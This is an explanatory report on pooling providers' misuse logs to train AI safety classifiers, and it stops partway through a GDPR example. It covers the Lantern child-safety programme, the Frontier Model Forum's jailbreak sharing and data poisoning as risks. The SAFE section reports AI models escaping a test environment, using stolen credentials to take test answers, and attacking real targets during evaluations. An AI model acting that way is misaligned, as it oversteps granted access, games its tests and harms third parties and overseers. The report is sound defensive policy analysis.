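# Pooling Misuse Logs to Train Safety Classifiers: Risks and Safeguards

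## What misuse logs are and why providers would pool them

Providers of AI models and online platforms monitor how people use their services and keep misuse logs. A misuse log is a record of a message or conversation that the provider judged to break its rules, with the label it was given and any data about the user. Providers use these logs to act against accounts and to train safety classifiers, which are models that label a message or conversation as safe or unsafe.

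Several organisations, called contributors, can combine their misuse logs, or data derived from them, in a pool. They would do so in the hope that a classifier trained on the abuse seen by many companies will catch more abuse than one trained on a single company's data. Platforms already share child-safety signals through a programme named Lantern, and large AI developers have a sharing agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

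### From a conversation to a training example

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that appears to come from a parcel company and asks the recipient to pay a small customs fee through a link. The chatbot writes it. A safety classifier scores each turn of the conversation from 0 to 1 and gives this one 0.91. That is above the provider's limit of 0.8, so the system flags the conversation.

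Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as Claude models with special prompts or extra training. OpenAI typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply and rarely bans accounts, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

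OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the next step, in which trained reviewers examine a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent. The reviewer may find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. In the invented case, the reviewer sees that the same user had earlier asked how to register a web address resembling the parcel company's, and enters the label "fraud". If the earlier messages had been about a staff course on recognising scams, the reviewer might well have dismissed the flag, even though the flagged request was identical.

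Labels are therefore judgements, and labellers can disagree. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which human annotators agreed only moderately about statements whose toxicity was implicit. Language models used in place of human labellers have biases too. Some models trained mainly to follow instructions flag too little abuse, while some that developers tuned for caution with human feedback flag too much. Two contributors with different labellers could send a pool opposite labels for the same message.

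Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs from its consumer products for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*). A log can hold more than the text of a chat. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) lists timestamps, session identifiers, refusals and rule violations among the data that can accompany a chat, along with the user's identifiers, device and location.

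A pool of misuse logs would have gaps wherever providers had promised not to keep customers' content or train on it. Microsoft does not store or train on prompts that its abuse monitoring reviews automatically, though people review some cases. OpenAI retains no content from some business customers, except images that may show child sexual abuse. It is developing a system for these customers that returns limited safety signals without revealing the prompts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*.

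Months later, engineers building a new classifier take the parcel message and its label from the log and add them to the training set. Anthropic lists conversations "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among the sources of its training data. A copy of the company's privacy policy held by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, shows that opting out of training does not exempt these conversations. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* stated that the company separated flagged content from the user's ID before training classifiers on it, but might reconnect the two to enforce its rules. Removing the ID also leaves in place any name or telephone number the user typed in the message.

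### How a classifier learns and decides

For each message in the training set, the classifier computes a score p between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the message is unsafe. Engineers measure the classifier's error with a loss function, commonly cross-entropy. The loss is −ln p for a message labeled "unsafe" and −ln(1 − p) for one labeled "safe". A message labeled "unsafe" adds a loss of 1.61 if its score is 0.2, but only 0.11 if its score is 0.9. Training adjusts the model's internal weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. It treats every label as correct, so a wrong label moves the scores in the wrong direction.

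Unsafe examples are usually scarce, which makes training harder. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports an experiment with 34,946 labelled prompt-response pairs, of which about 1,260 (3.6%) were harmful. Ordinary training worked poorly. The researchers compared it with remedies such as giving harmful pairs more weight in the loss, repeating them, or dropping harmless pairs until the harmful share reached 20%.

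However, rebalancing the training data can increase false alarms. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a safety classifier for Taiwan, compared a version trained on data with the natural share of unsafe content, 7.2%, with one trained on a balanced set. The version trained on the natural mix raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more unsafe content. Misuse logs contain hardly any safe messages apart from those flagged by mistake, so contributors to a pool would have to add ordinary traffic from elsewhere, and the amount they added would affect the classifier's errors.

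Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.8, the parcel message, which scored 0.91, is flagged, while a message that scored 0.7 is not. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch more abuse but also flag more harmless messages. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, recommends adjusting the threshold to avoid excessive filtering while keeping some of the safety benefit. Providers can reasonably choose different thresholds, with a low one where a person will check the result and a high one where the system blocks a reply automatically. A flag from one contributor may therefore indicate much weaker suspicion than a flag from another.

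### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of safe messages that it labels unsafe, and its false negative rate is the share of unsafe messages that it labels safe. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually unsafe. A classifier can have low false positive and false negative rates and still have very low precision.

Suppose a provider handles a million messages, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its classifier misses 10% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

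| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abusive messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 abusive messages, but it also flags 9,990 safe ones. Its precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. In general, if r is the share of messages that are abusive, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, then

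precision = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f].

When r is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. To raise precision to 50% in this example without missing more abuse, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

Rates of abusive content can be even lower than one in a thousand. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often ChatGPT's replies broke OpenAI's content rules. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5 and 38.0 from its successor, GPT-5.1. The figures for extremist content were 0.1 and 2.0. Abusive requests are presumably more common than abusive replies, since a model refuses many of them. Still, at 38 cases in 100,000, the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 3%.

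A pool of unchecked flags would therefore consist mostly of messages from innocent people. Adding contributors would not improve the ratio, since ten providers like the one in the example would contribute 9,000 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones.

Human review helps a great deal but still leaves errors. If reviewers correctly judged 95% of both the abusive and the safe messages that were flagged, they would confirm 855 of the 900 abusive messages and mistakenly confirm about 500 safe ones. More than a third of the confirmed cases would still be wrong. Anyone deciding whether to accept a contributor's data would want to know who checked the labels and how often they made mistakes.

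### The reasons to pool

Misuse is rare, which makes flags unreliable but also makes real examples valuable. At a rate of 2 in 100,000, a provider has to search 50 million replies to collect 1,000 examples of extremist content. The largest companies can do that. A small provider with five million replies a month would find only about a hundred examples in that time, too few to cover many languages or styles of attack. Pooling should help small providers most, and large ones mainly with the rarest kinds of abuse.

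de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, points out that people banned by one developer can also turn to another's model, or spread their work over several models from the start so that no single company notices. He proposes a central reporting system that would alert other developers. A shared training set would address the same problem differently, by letting the second provider's classifier recognise a method that only the first had seen.

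Recent evidence from cybersecurity supports part of this argument. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to a passage quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

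Pooling would affect only one of these two routes. A reseller passes on paid access to a company's model, so the provider sees the reseller's account and not the person using the model. Comparing records could reveal when the same reseller or the same prompts turn up at several providers. An attacker who runs an open model on a private machine has no provider to keep a misuse log, and even a very good classifier trained on pooled data could not stop that attacker.

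### What contributors can share

Contributors have several alternatives to sharing whole conversations. The least revealing is to share a hash, a short code computed from a file. Another company can use the hash to recognise copies of the file without receiving it. Anthropic already compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Hashes work well for files that circulate unchanged but are of little use for prompts, because rewording a prompt changes its hash.

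Sharing an account identifier, such as an email address, reveals that another company suspects a particular person of misuse, though it reveals nothing that the person wrote. Keywords and prompts reveal the method of abuse. If one provider shares a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it should refuse, others can train their classifiers on it. The prompt may also contain private details or dangerous instructions. A labelled conversation includes the context that the reviewer relied on, along with everything else the user told the chatbot in that conversation.

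Two further forms of pooling share the results of training instead of the text. In federated learning, each contributor trains on its own data and sends only model updates, which are changes to the model's weights. Alternatively, one organisation can train a classifier and give the finished model to others. OpenAI uses one such classifier, Safer, from the child-protection organisation Thorn, alongside blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation (OpenAI, 2025). It is harder to judge how much these forms reveal. A recipient cannot read messages directly from a model or its updates, but a model can retain traces of many thousands of messages, and a skilled recipient can test for them.

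The documents AI providers publish describe lighter kinds of exchange. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company uses findings from misuse cases to improve its own classifiers and shares "what we've learned" with governments, partners and the public. OpenAI's account of its enforcement covers bans, appeals and referrals to the police. Neither describes providers pooling raw flagged conversations.

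*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, makes the closest proposal. It urges AI providers to join data-sharing programmes so that more of them can see adversarial prompts from other platforms. This would pool prompts rather than conversations. Providers could run a fuller exchange without announcing it, but Nicholas found in 2024 that they were reluctant to show chat logs even to vetted researchers, for fear of harming users' privacy, their own reputations and their trade secrets. Evidence about how a shared pool of logs would work has to come mostly from similar cases.

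Those cases bear on four risks. An adversary can poison the pool by adding training examples chosen to make the classifier err in ways the adversary wants. The pool can expose flagged users (people whose messages a provider labelled unsafe, rightly or wrongly) to other contributors and to anyone who breaks in or extracts traces of the data from the trained model. It can leak harmful material, such as working jailbreaks, to people who would use it. Contributors can also apply one country's or language's labels in places where they do not fit, so that the classifier flags ordinary speech there or misses real abuse.

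## Lantern: child-safety signals shared between platforms

Lantern is a programme through which technology companies warn one another about the sexual abuse of children on their services. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, launched it in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. Offenders often use several services. They may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a private messaging app and demand money through a payment company. Meta (2023), which helped set up Lantern, pointed out that offenders removed from one platform may carry on at another. Members share short signals about such abuse, not logs of whole conversations.

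### How a signal moves between companies

When a company finds a breach of its child-safety rules, it first acts on its own service, for example by closing the account, and reports illegal activity to the authorities or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. The company can then upload a signal to ThreatExchange, a data-sharing platform that Meta built and provides to Lantern for free. A signal can point to abusive content, using a hash, web address or keyword, or to a person, using a username, email address or other account information.

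Other companies search these signals or match them against their own records. If they find a match, their staff review the account's activity or the file's use on their own service, decide whether it breaks their rules, and can report the outcome to Lantern.

In one case from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Twitch uploaded signals about activity it had already reported to NCMEC. The signals led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be sexually exploiting several boys. Meta also found an Instagram account on which he posed as a teenage girl, and public sources suggested he was head coach at a children's football academy in the UK. Police later arrested him.

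A few signals can lead to many accounts. During the pilot, the file-storage company MEGA gave Meta web addresses that it had confirmed contained abuse imagery. Meta investigated behaviour linked to those addresses and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023*.

Much of this work is still manual. In 2025, 22 of the 31 enrolled companies used Lantern through an ordinary user interface, five had connected their own software to it, and four had not finished setting up access. Meta has since tried to get more members to connect their software, at a hackathon described in the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*.

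### More signals, fewer accounts

Fifteen companies shared signals in 2025, up from eight the year before. Together they uploaded 983,602 signals, and recipients acted against about 31,500 accounts. The table compares these figures with earlier ones from the 2023 report and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The first column includes the pilot. The actions counted are those of recipients and exclude any the uploading company had already taken.

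| | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web addresses uploaded | 277,197 | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes uploaded | 299,902 | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Pieces of account information uploaded | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Keywords and AI prompts uploaded | 36,197 | 367 | 32,729 |
| **All signals uploaded** | **768,044** | **296,336** | **983,602** |
| Accounts acted against | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
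| Web addresses acted against | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of new signals more than tripled, while the number of accounts acted against fell by 69%. One likely reason is that companies shared 87% less account information, the type of signal that leads most directly to an account. The Tech Coalition says it wants to reverse this decline. The decline cannot be the whole explanation, however, because action against web addresses fell by 80% even though companies uploaded four times as many of them in 2025 as in 2024.

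The Tech Coalition also mentions stale signals, which concern activity that recipients have already found and dealt with. If these account for much of the fall, the lower figure partly reflects better detection by individual companies. 2024 may also have been an unusually productive year because new members were working through a backlog. Enrolment rose from 12 companies to 26 that year, and at least one newcomer checked old signals against recent activity on its platform, which a company can do only once.

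Missing reports are less likely to explain the drop, because the number of companies reporting outcomes rose from ten for 2024 to 26 for 2025. Companies have also changed how they track outcomes, and a change at one large platform could account for most of the drop. Outsiders can't check this because the Tech Coalition publishes only combined totals.

The 2025 figures count keywords and AI prompts together, so prompts could be most of the 32,729 items or almost none. The report's breakdowns by type of harm include at most 135 of these items, 36 related to grooming and 99 to sadistic exploitation. The report separately counts 5,641 signals about AI-generated material, but these are all web addresses from social media companies, most commonly links to services that produce fake nude images. AI providers may contribute more prompts in future. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through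 signal sharing* now lists 35 participants, including OpenAI.

### Checks before a company shares

Many of Lantern's safeguards respond to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023). The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to examine Lantern before its launch.

The first safeguard is vetting applicants, who must have staff who can review signals by hand, public rules against child abuse, a privacy policy that covers sharing, adequate security and a working appeals process. This reduces the risk that a careless member will leak personal data or close accounts on weak evidence. It should also make it harder for a hostile organisation to join and plant false signals. Members must pass a compliance review every year, and one company that failed in 2024 had to leave.

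Each member signs a common legal agreement that lets the Tech Coalition remove a company that breaks the terms. Without such an agreement, a recipient could use data gathered to protect children for other purposes, and the company that supplied it would have little recourse.

A signal must also be necessary and proportionate to the violation, so that flagged users aren't needlessly exposed. If an email address is enough for another company to find the account, the uploader has no reason to attach the user's private messages. At the launch, the Tech Coalition also barred signals from including passport and social security numbers, details of employment and education, and sensitive personal characteristics.

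Some participants told BSR that signals often lacked the context they needed to verify them. A reviewer who receives only a username has to rely entirely on what the user did on the reviewer's own platform. More context would make mistakes easier to catch, but it would expose more about everyone named in a signal, including people the uploader had wrongly accused.

Companies that upload signals to Lantern must attach at least one tag from a common list. The tags address the risk that companies mean different things by the same word. "Grooming", for example, has one tag for inappropriate contact that is not yet sexual and another for sexual conversation. The tags also address the risk that Lantern expands beyond child abuse. BSR worried that political pressure might lead American companies to ban material about transgender health in the name of child safety and then upload signals about it.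 A fixed list makes this harder to do openly, but it still relies on companies to apply the tags honestly.

Companies also have to check a signal before uploading it, but they seem not to have always done so. Web addresses were the largest category of uploads in both 2024 and 2025, and most of those uploaded in 2024 carried only the general tag for abuse material. The Tech Coalition suggested that companies might have found these addresses in advertisements or discussions and uploaded them without opening them. Someone who has read only an advertisement for a site cannot confirm what is on it.

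### Human review before action

A company that receives a signal through Lantern has to investigate and find a breach of its own rules before it closes an account or removes a file. This requirement is meant to stop one company's mistake from spreading to all the others.

Signal sharing works best when the second company has evidence of its own. Suppose a parent photographs their child for a doctor, and the first company mistakes the photo for abuse imagery and uploads the parent's email address. A second company that finds the parent's account will probably see nothing suspicious and should leave it alone. If the first company uploads a hash of the photo instead, and the parent has stored the same photo with the second company, the second company's reviewer will see the same ambiguous image and may well make the same mistake.

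Agreement between companies can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. In a 2025 case, signals from Meta matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, and the Tech Coalition reported that this strengthened confidence in the earlier decisions. That is reasonable if each company had seen different behaviour, but much less so if they had all reacted to the same file.

Reviewing signals also takes time. If a company spent one minute on each signal uploaded in 2025, it would need about 16,400 hours, or roughly eight people working full time for a year. A company can avoid most of this work by using software to find matches and having people examine only those. Even so, a small platform with a few moderators may struggle to investigate each match properly.

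BSR found in 2023 that most participants checked signals by hand but that others might act on them automatically. Since then the Tech Coalition has asked applicants for more detailed confirmation that they have enough reviewers, and it requires annual training and a compliance survey. Thirty of the 31 members completed the requirements for 2025, and the other joined too late in the year to take part. These checks are useful but depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. A company can answer the survey correctly even if its moderators are short of time and approve every signal they get from Lantern.

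### Correcting and deleting signals

Recipients can give feedback on other companies' signals, including whether a signal matches its description. This addresses the risk that a wrong signal stays in the database and misleads one company after another. But only the uploader can delete a signal, so a recipient that finds a mistake can only record its doubts and wait for the uploader to act.

Retention limits reduce the risks of keeping signals for too long. An email address may pass to a new owner, an offender may abandon an account, and any stored personal data could be exposed in a breach. The Tech Coalition sets retention periods according to factors such as the sensitivity of the data, legal requirements and the harm that early deletion might cause.

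Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, made up of 24,905 hashes, 18,243 web addresses, 609 keywords and 453 pieces of account information. Companies delete signals that have reached their time limit as well as signals that turn out not to belong in Lantern, so the total is not a count of errors. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date of the deletion and the type of signal, which protects the people concerned but leaves no record of how many signals were mistaken.

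Lantern has special rules for suspects who are children. In 2023 it barred sharing any information about minors except hashes of abuse imagery, and BSR advised keeping this ban unless evidence showed that sharing was necessary. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a protocol for cases in which a minor is the main perpetrator. The uploader must take extra care to verify the signal and the need to share it, attach a special tag, and work with the Tech Coalition to share it only with the company directly concerned.

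This limits how many companies learn of an accusation against a child, and so how many might wrongly ban or report that child. The argument for sharing at all is that some cases are very serious. In 2025 Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing abuse material, and the signals it shared helped Roblox and Discord find further accounts.

### BSR's objections and the Tech Coalition's replies

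BSR supported Lantern's aim and judged that it could fill a gap in child protection. BSR was working for the Tech Coalition, so its assessment is not fully independent, although it consulted children's rights and digital rights groups. Its main objection was that sharing signals could multiply the harm of a single mistake.

On privacy, BSR expected companies to collect and store more personal data to make their signals useful. A leak could expose people to vigilante attacks or wrongful detention, and nobody could make the information private again. The Tech Coalition has since made two-factor authentication mandatory and let companies limit their signals to selected members. In 2024 it also reported that it was prioritizing small, high-quality uploads over large ones. The following year's uploads were more than three times as large but contained far less account information.

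BSR's due process concern was that a person banned by several companies would have to appeal to each one separately. The Tech Coalition requires every member to offer appeals and to remove its own signals when they no longer apply, but the appeals remain separate. If a company that received a signal upholds an appeal, the signal can stay in the database, and other members can keep acting on it, until the company that uploaded it agrees to remove it.

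BSR identified groups that are more likely than others to need an appeal: gay and transgender people and sex workers, whom prejudice already associates with abuse, and speakers of languages in which classifiers perform poorly. It asked the Tech Coalition to monitor signals in languages other than English. The Tech Coalition replied that its quality checks would over time allow it to study the volume of signals by language, but its annual reports don't include that breakdown.

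Pressure to act on every signal comes mainly from the law. Some governments require platforms to find and remove abuse material, or are considering it. A company might fear legal consequences if it did nothing about a signal and later turned out to have hosted an abuser. BSR thought this fear could lead companies to act automatically or to stay out of Lantern. The Tech Coalition stresses that membership is voluntary and that each company decides for itself. Lantern's own rules do allow this, but a company's lawyers may still worry that a court would see the matter differently.

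Governments may also seek access to a central database, including some that would use it to pursue people for conduct that is not a crime. Members promise to challenge such attempts and to tell the other parties about them. The Tech Coalition's policy, adopted in 2024, is to reject requests whenever possible and otherwise to disclose as little as the law allows. That year, three companies told the coalition they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The coalition did not publish who made the requests or what the companies handed over, and its 2025 report gives no count.

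BSR made 19 recommendations. The Tech Coalition replied in 2023 that it had implemented nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. Those ten included a recommendation for outside audits and access for trusted researchers, which the Coalition promised only to explore. BSR argued little for this recommendation. The explanation printed under it is about how viewers report videos on Twitch, and seems to have come from a different assessment.

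In 2025 BSR conducted two more reviews. It expected AI-generated abuse imagery to lead to more cases and to make offenders more likely to be minors. It also examined the inclusion of financial institutions, since a person who loses a payment account may lose access to much of economic life. These institutions can receive signals but not upload them, which at least prevents a bank's suspicions from spreading to other members.

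### The missing error rate

In 2023, BSR asked the Tech Coalition to publish how many signals proved unsubstantiated and how many accounts companies had removed by mistake. None of the three annual reports gives either figure, and none gives an error rate for signals or the number of successful appeals.

In a small 2024 pilot, one platform noticed offenders directing people to particular usernames on another service and passed those usernames to the company that ran it. That company investigated and took action on 73.5% of them, a high success rate for leads. The other 26.5% were not necessarily false accusations, since some of those accounts may have been inactive or may have broken no rule that the company could confirm. The success rate also does not establish that every action the company took was correct.

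The Tech Coalition has not published error figures for Lantern, so readers cannot tell how many innocent people it harms. If 1% of the actions against accounts in 2025 were mistaken, they affected about 315 accounts; if 10% were mistaken, they affected about 3,150. The published information is consistent with either rate. Readers also cannot tell how much human review contributes, because companies do not publish how many signals they investigate and reject. If reviewers reject many, they are probably catching mistakes. If they reject almost none, the signals may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving them too readily.

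Successful appeals would give only a minimum figure for errors, because some people never appeal and those who do may not know that another company's signal prompted the ban. Still, counting appeals by type of signal would help the Tech Coalition see where its mistakes were concentrated. BSR recognised that openness could help offenders manipulate the system and could expose companies to lawsuits. The risk of manipulation seems a weak reason to withhold an overall error rate, since an offender could learn very little from it.

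### Leads for investigators and examples for training

Lantern's signals are leads, which can be useful even if they are often wrong, as long as someone checks them before acting. A training example has to meet a higher standard, because training treats its label as correct and the resulting classifier applies what it learned to people with no connection to the original case.

Suppose a company uploads 1,000 prompts and has wrongly tagged 50 of them as abusive. If another company uses all 1,000 as leads and its reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, it will act wrongly in five cases. If it instead adds the prompts to a training set without checking them, the classifier learns from 50 wrong labels and may then flag every new message that resembles the mislabeled prompts. Reviewers could examine those flags, but the classifier would keep producing more. The company would also have to check the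 labels before training to get the protection that human review gives in Lantern.

Most of the data in Lantern would be of little use for training a classifier of conversations. Hashes and usernames don't show how abusers write, and the law tightly restricts who may possess the images the hashes identify. Keywords and prompts are the most promising material, but they make up only 3% of the signals from 2025. Like misuse logs, they also come without the harmless messages that training needs as well.

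Mistakes are also harder to undo after training. A company that deletes a false lead can reopen the case and restore the account, but deleting the item from the pool doesn't change a classifier already trained on it. Each company that trained on the item would have to retrain its model or remove the item's effect some other way.

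## The AI developers' sharing agreement and the law around it

Most of Lantern's members run services that carry other people's messages, files or payments. The developers of the most capable AI models have a separate sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. The agreement mainly covers attacks on the models and help that models might give to people building weapons. Much less is public about what the Forum's members exchange than about what Lantern's members do.

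### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the members could share. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) then signed an agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing under it is voluntary.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or openings for data poisoning. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A member might report a suspected attacker or the technical traces of an attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

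Most entries in a provider's misuse logs fall outside all three categories. The parcel scam described earlier is ordinary fraud, and a user who gets the message just by asking for it has not used a new attack. If the model had refused and the user had then used a jailbreak to get the message, the jailbreak would fit the first category, but the fraud still would not.

The Forum's progress report of February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, adds that members may share "information and artifacts related to jailbreaks", but it does not define "artifacts". The term could mean only the text of the prompt, or it could also include the model's reply, a program that generates variations of the prompt, and notes on which models the prompt worked against. Some jailbreaks build up over many turns, and reproducing them requires most of the conversation.

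The origin of a jailbreak matters as much as its form. Sharing one that a company's own testers wrote exposes no customer, but one from a misuse log is something a flagged user typed, and it may contain personal details.

According to the progress report, members have shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts (biology or cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends) and related datasets for evaluating models. In the Forum's published account, these datasets come closest to a joint collection of examples, but their stated purpose is testing.

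Training a safety classifier on shared material nevertheless seems to be allowed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security. Members may use shared information to improve systems that detect potential misuse and to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning models with known safety gaps. A member could take 50 shared jailbreaks, have a model write 100 variants of each, and train on the 5,000 results. That would keep the original users' words out of the training set. But if one of the 50 were a harmless prompt mislabelled as a jailbreak, the training set would contain 100 mislabelled examples.

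### The extension to model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It has many legitimate uses, but some companies do it on an industrial scale in violation of the model provider's terms. Chinese actors have reportedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of interactions with American models.

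Detecting this copying requires information about customers, because a copier can spread requests over many accounts and several providers so that no single account looks unusual. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that companies share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A pool of such records would resemble Lantern's account signals more than a collection of jailbreaks, and would pose the same danger to a customer whom one company had wrongly suspected.

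The developers seem to have stayed cautious. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional hearing in June that antitrust law had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

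### What the Forum has not disclosed

The Forum's published accounts do not make clear whether members exchange users' conversations or labelled training examples. "Jailbreak repositories" could mean a few hundred prompts from professional testers or a large extract from misuse logs. The first seems more likely, because it avoids most of the privacy problems and the Forum says it prefers a small amount of useful information to a large volume. But the second is also consistent with the three categories and the nine uses.

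The accounts also don't include the number of items shared, a breakdown by company, or a description of how recipients check what they receive. A member could test a suspected jailbreak prompt on its own model, which is a better check than most Lantern members have. It could less easily check another company's claim that a user account belonged to an attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that the agreement's first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but describes none of them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since others could use a published jailbreak. Publishing annual totals would carry little of that risk, and Lantern does so even though its subject is at least as sensitive.

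The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models. Small providers, which have the fewest examples of misuse of their own, would presumably wait longest. The Forum also intends to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to release publicly. These could include a finished classifier, which would let a small company benefit without seeing the prompts it was trained on.

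### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a different kind of exchange. The alliance had formed a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that three of its models had attacked real targets during evaluations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to public comment. The exchange would collect reports of such incidents.

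SAFE is modelled on aviation, where pilots and others report mishaps confidentially to a system that NASA runs. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system broke into someone else's system, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. This would apply even if the AI system had appeared to believe that the target was simulated. Members would also have to report some near misses.

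| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six large AI developers | Any developer, user of AI, cloud company, researcher or infrastructure operator that joins |
| What prompts sharing | A member's own decision | An incident or near miss that fits the definition |
| Deadline | None published | Four business days for a first confidential report |
| Typical content | Jailbreaks, attack methods, findings about capabilities | An account of what an AI agent did, with evidence preserved |
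| Public output | Occasional progress reports | A preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and shared recommendations |

Members would also have to tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would have to give an update on repairs within 90 days. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May, before SAFE existed, that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to understand the cause already. SAFE's draft partly avoids this problem by separating the first report from the later ones.

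SAFE would supply few examples for training a classifier, but they would be very detailed. Under the draft, members must preserve evidence that includes prompts, the record of each step an agent took, the tools it called, and the identities and credentials it used. If an agent went through a company's email, its record would be full of that email. Preserving this evidence need not mean sending it to the exchange, though an Nvidia executive told Axios that outside experts should be able to examine it. SAFE might also publish detection rules and reusable tests, which companies could use without receiving any raw records.

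SAFE has two main weaknesses, both related to participation. The draft offers no legal protection to a company that reports something damaging about itself. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) also reported at the launch that Amazon and Microsoft had contributed tools but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. An exchange without those three would miss many of the incidents that prompted it.

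### What providers' own terms allow

Each company has also made promises to its users, whatever an agreement between companies permits. Anthropic's promises, described earlier, allow it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and train on them even if the user has opted out. Google stated in 2025, in its notice for the Gemini app, that it could keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even after the user deleted their history.

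Terms differ more on who may receive the data. OpenAI's privacy policy, in force from January 2024, listed "industry peers" as possible recipients of personal data, for instance when the company found a breach of its rules or wanted to prevent fraud. That wording could cover pooling logs. Anthropic's statement, quoted earlier, that it shares what it has learned less clearly covers whole conversations.

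Retention limits would be hard to keep across several companies. Suppose a provider may hold a flagged conversation until January 2028 and sends it to a pool in December 2027. If the pool applies its own two-year limit from arrival, a copy remains until December 2029. To prevent this, each record would need to carry the contributor's deletion date.

Separating conversations from accounts protects users but makes it harder to withdraw a conversation from the pool. If a provider has destroyed the link, it can no longer tell which pooled conversation belongs to the person asking for deletion. A provider could instead give each record a random number and privately keep the list that matches numbers to accounts. It could then recall a record without revealing to the pool's other members whose it was.

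### One flagged conversation under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Suppose the user who requested the parcel message lives in Lyon and a French company runs the chatbot. The user typed a telephone number for the message and mentioned an illness while explaining why they needed money. The company's reviewer has labelled the conversation "fraud", and the company now wants to send it to a pool in the United States, where several developers will use it to train safety classifiers.

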